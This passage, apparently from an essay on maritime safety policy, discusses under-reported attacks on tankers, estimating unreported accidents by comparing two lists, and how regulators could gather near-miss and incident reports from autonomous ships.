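The evidence of under-reporting is mostly indirect. BIMCO acknowledges that many attacks never become public. Journalists counted up to 50 affected tankers in 2026, far more than the two that American agencies first announced, but their count includes suspected cases, so it doesn't prove that owners concealed the rest.

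Regulators could better estimate how many accidents go unreported by comparing two independent lists. If an authority knows of 40 accidents, an insurer knows of 50 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. The authority would then know of 40% of them. The true share may be lower, because serious accidents tend to reach both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

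### Learning from near misses

An owner who reports a near miss may be giving evidence to a future claimant. Regulators should therefore keep safety reports separate from liability claims, while leaving courts free to obtain the original logs. Automatic triggers would also make reporting depend less on the owner's willingness. The ship's systems could send a report whenever the ship enters a fallback state, a person overrides a manoeuvre, two position sources conflict or another vessel passes closer than a set distance.

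Each incident report should state the software version, voyage phase, visibility, warning time, number of ships under supervision and whether the other vessel had to move out of the way. Regulators also need the operating hours for each version so that they can compare incident rates.

Automatic reports leave out anything the software fails to detect, such as a fishing boat. Pilots, coastguards and the crews of other ships should be able to report to the same database, and someone should compare a sample of the ships' logs with shore radar. An international register of individual cases is practical, since the IMO and the International Labour Organization already run one for abandoned seafarers, which recorded 409 new cases in 2025. The safety committee's planned data repository for autonomous ships should publish anonymised cases as well as totals, so that owners in one country can check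 whether a fault found in another affects the software they use.
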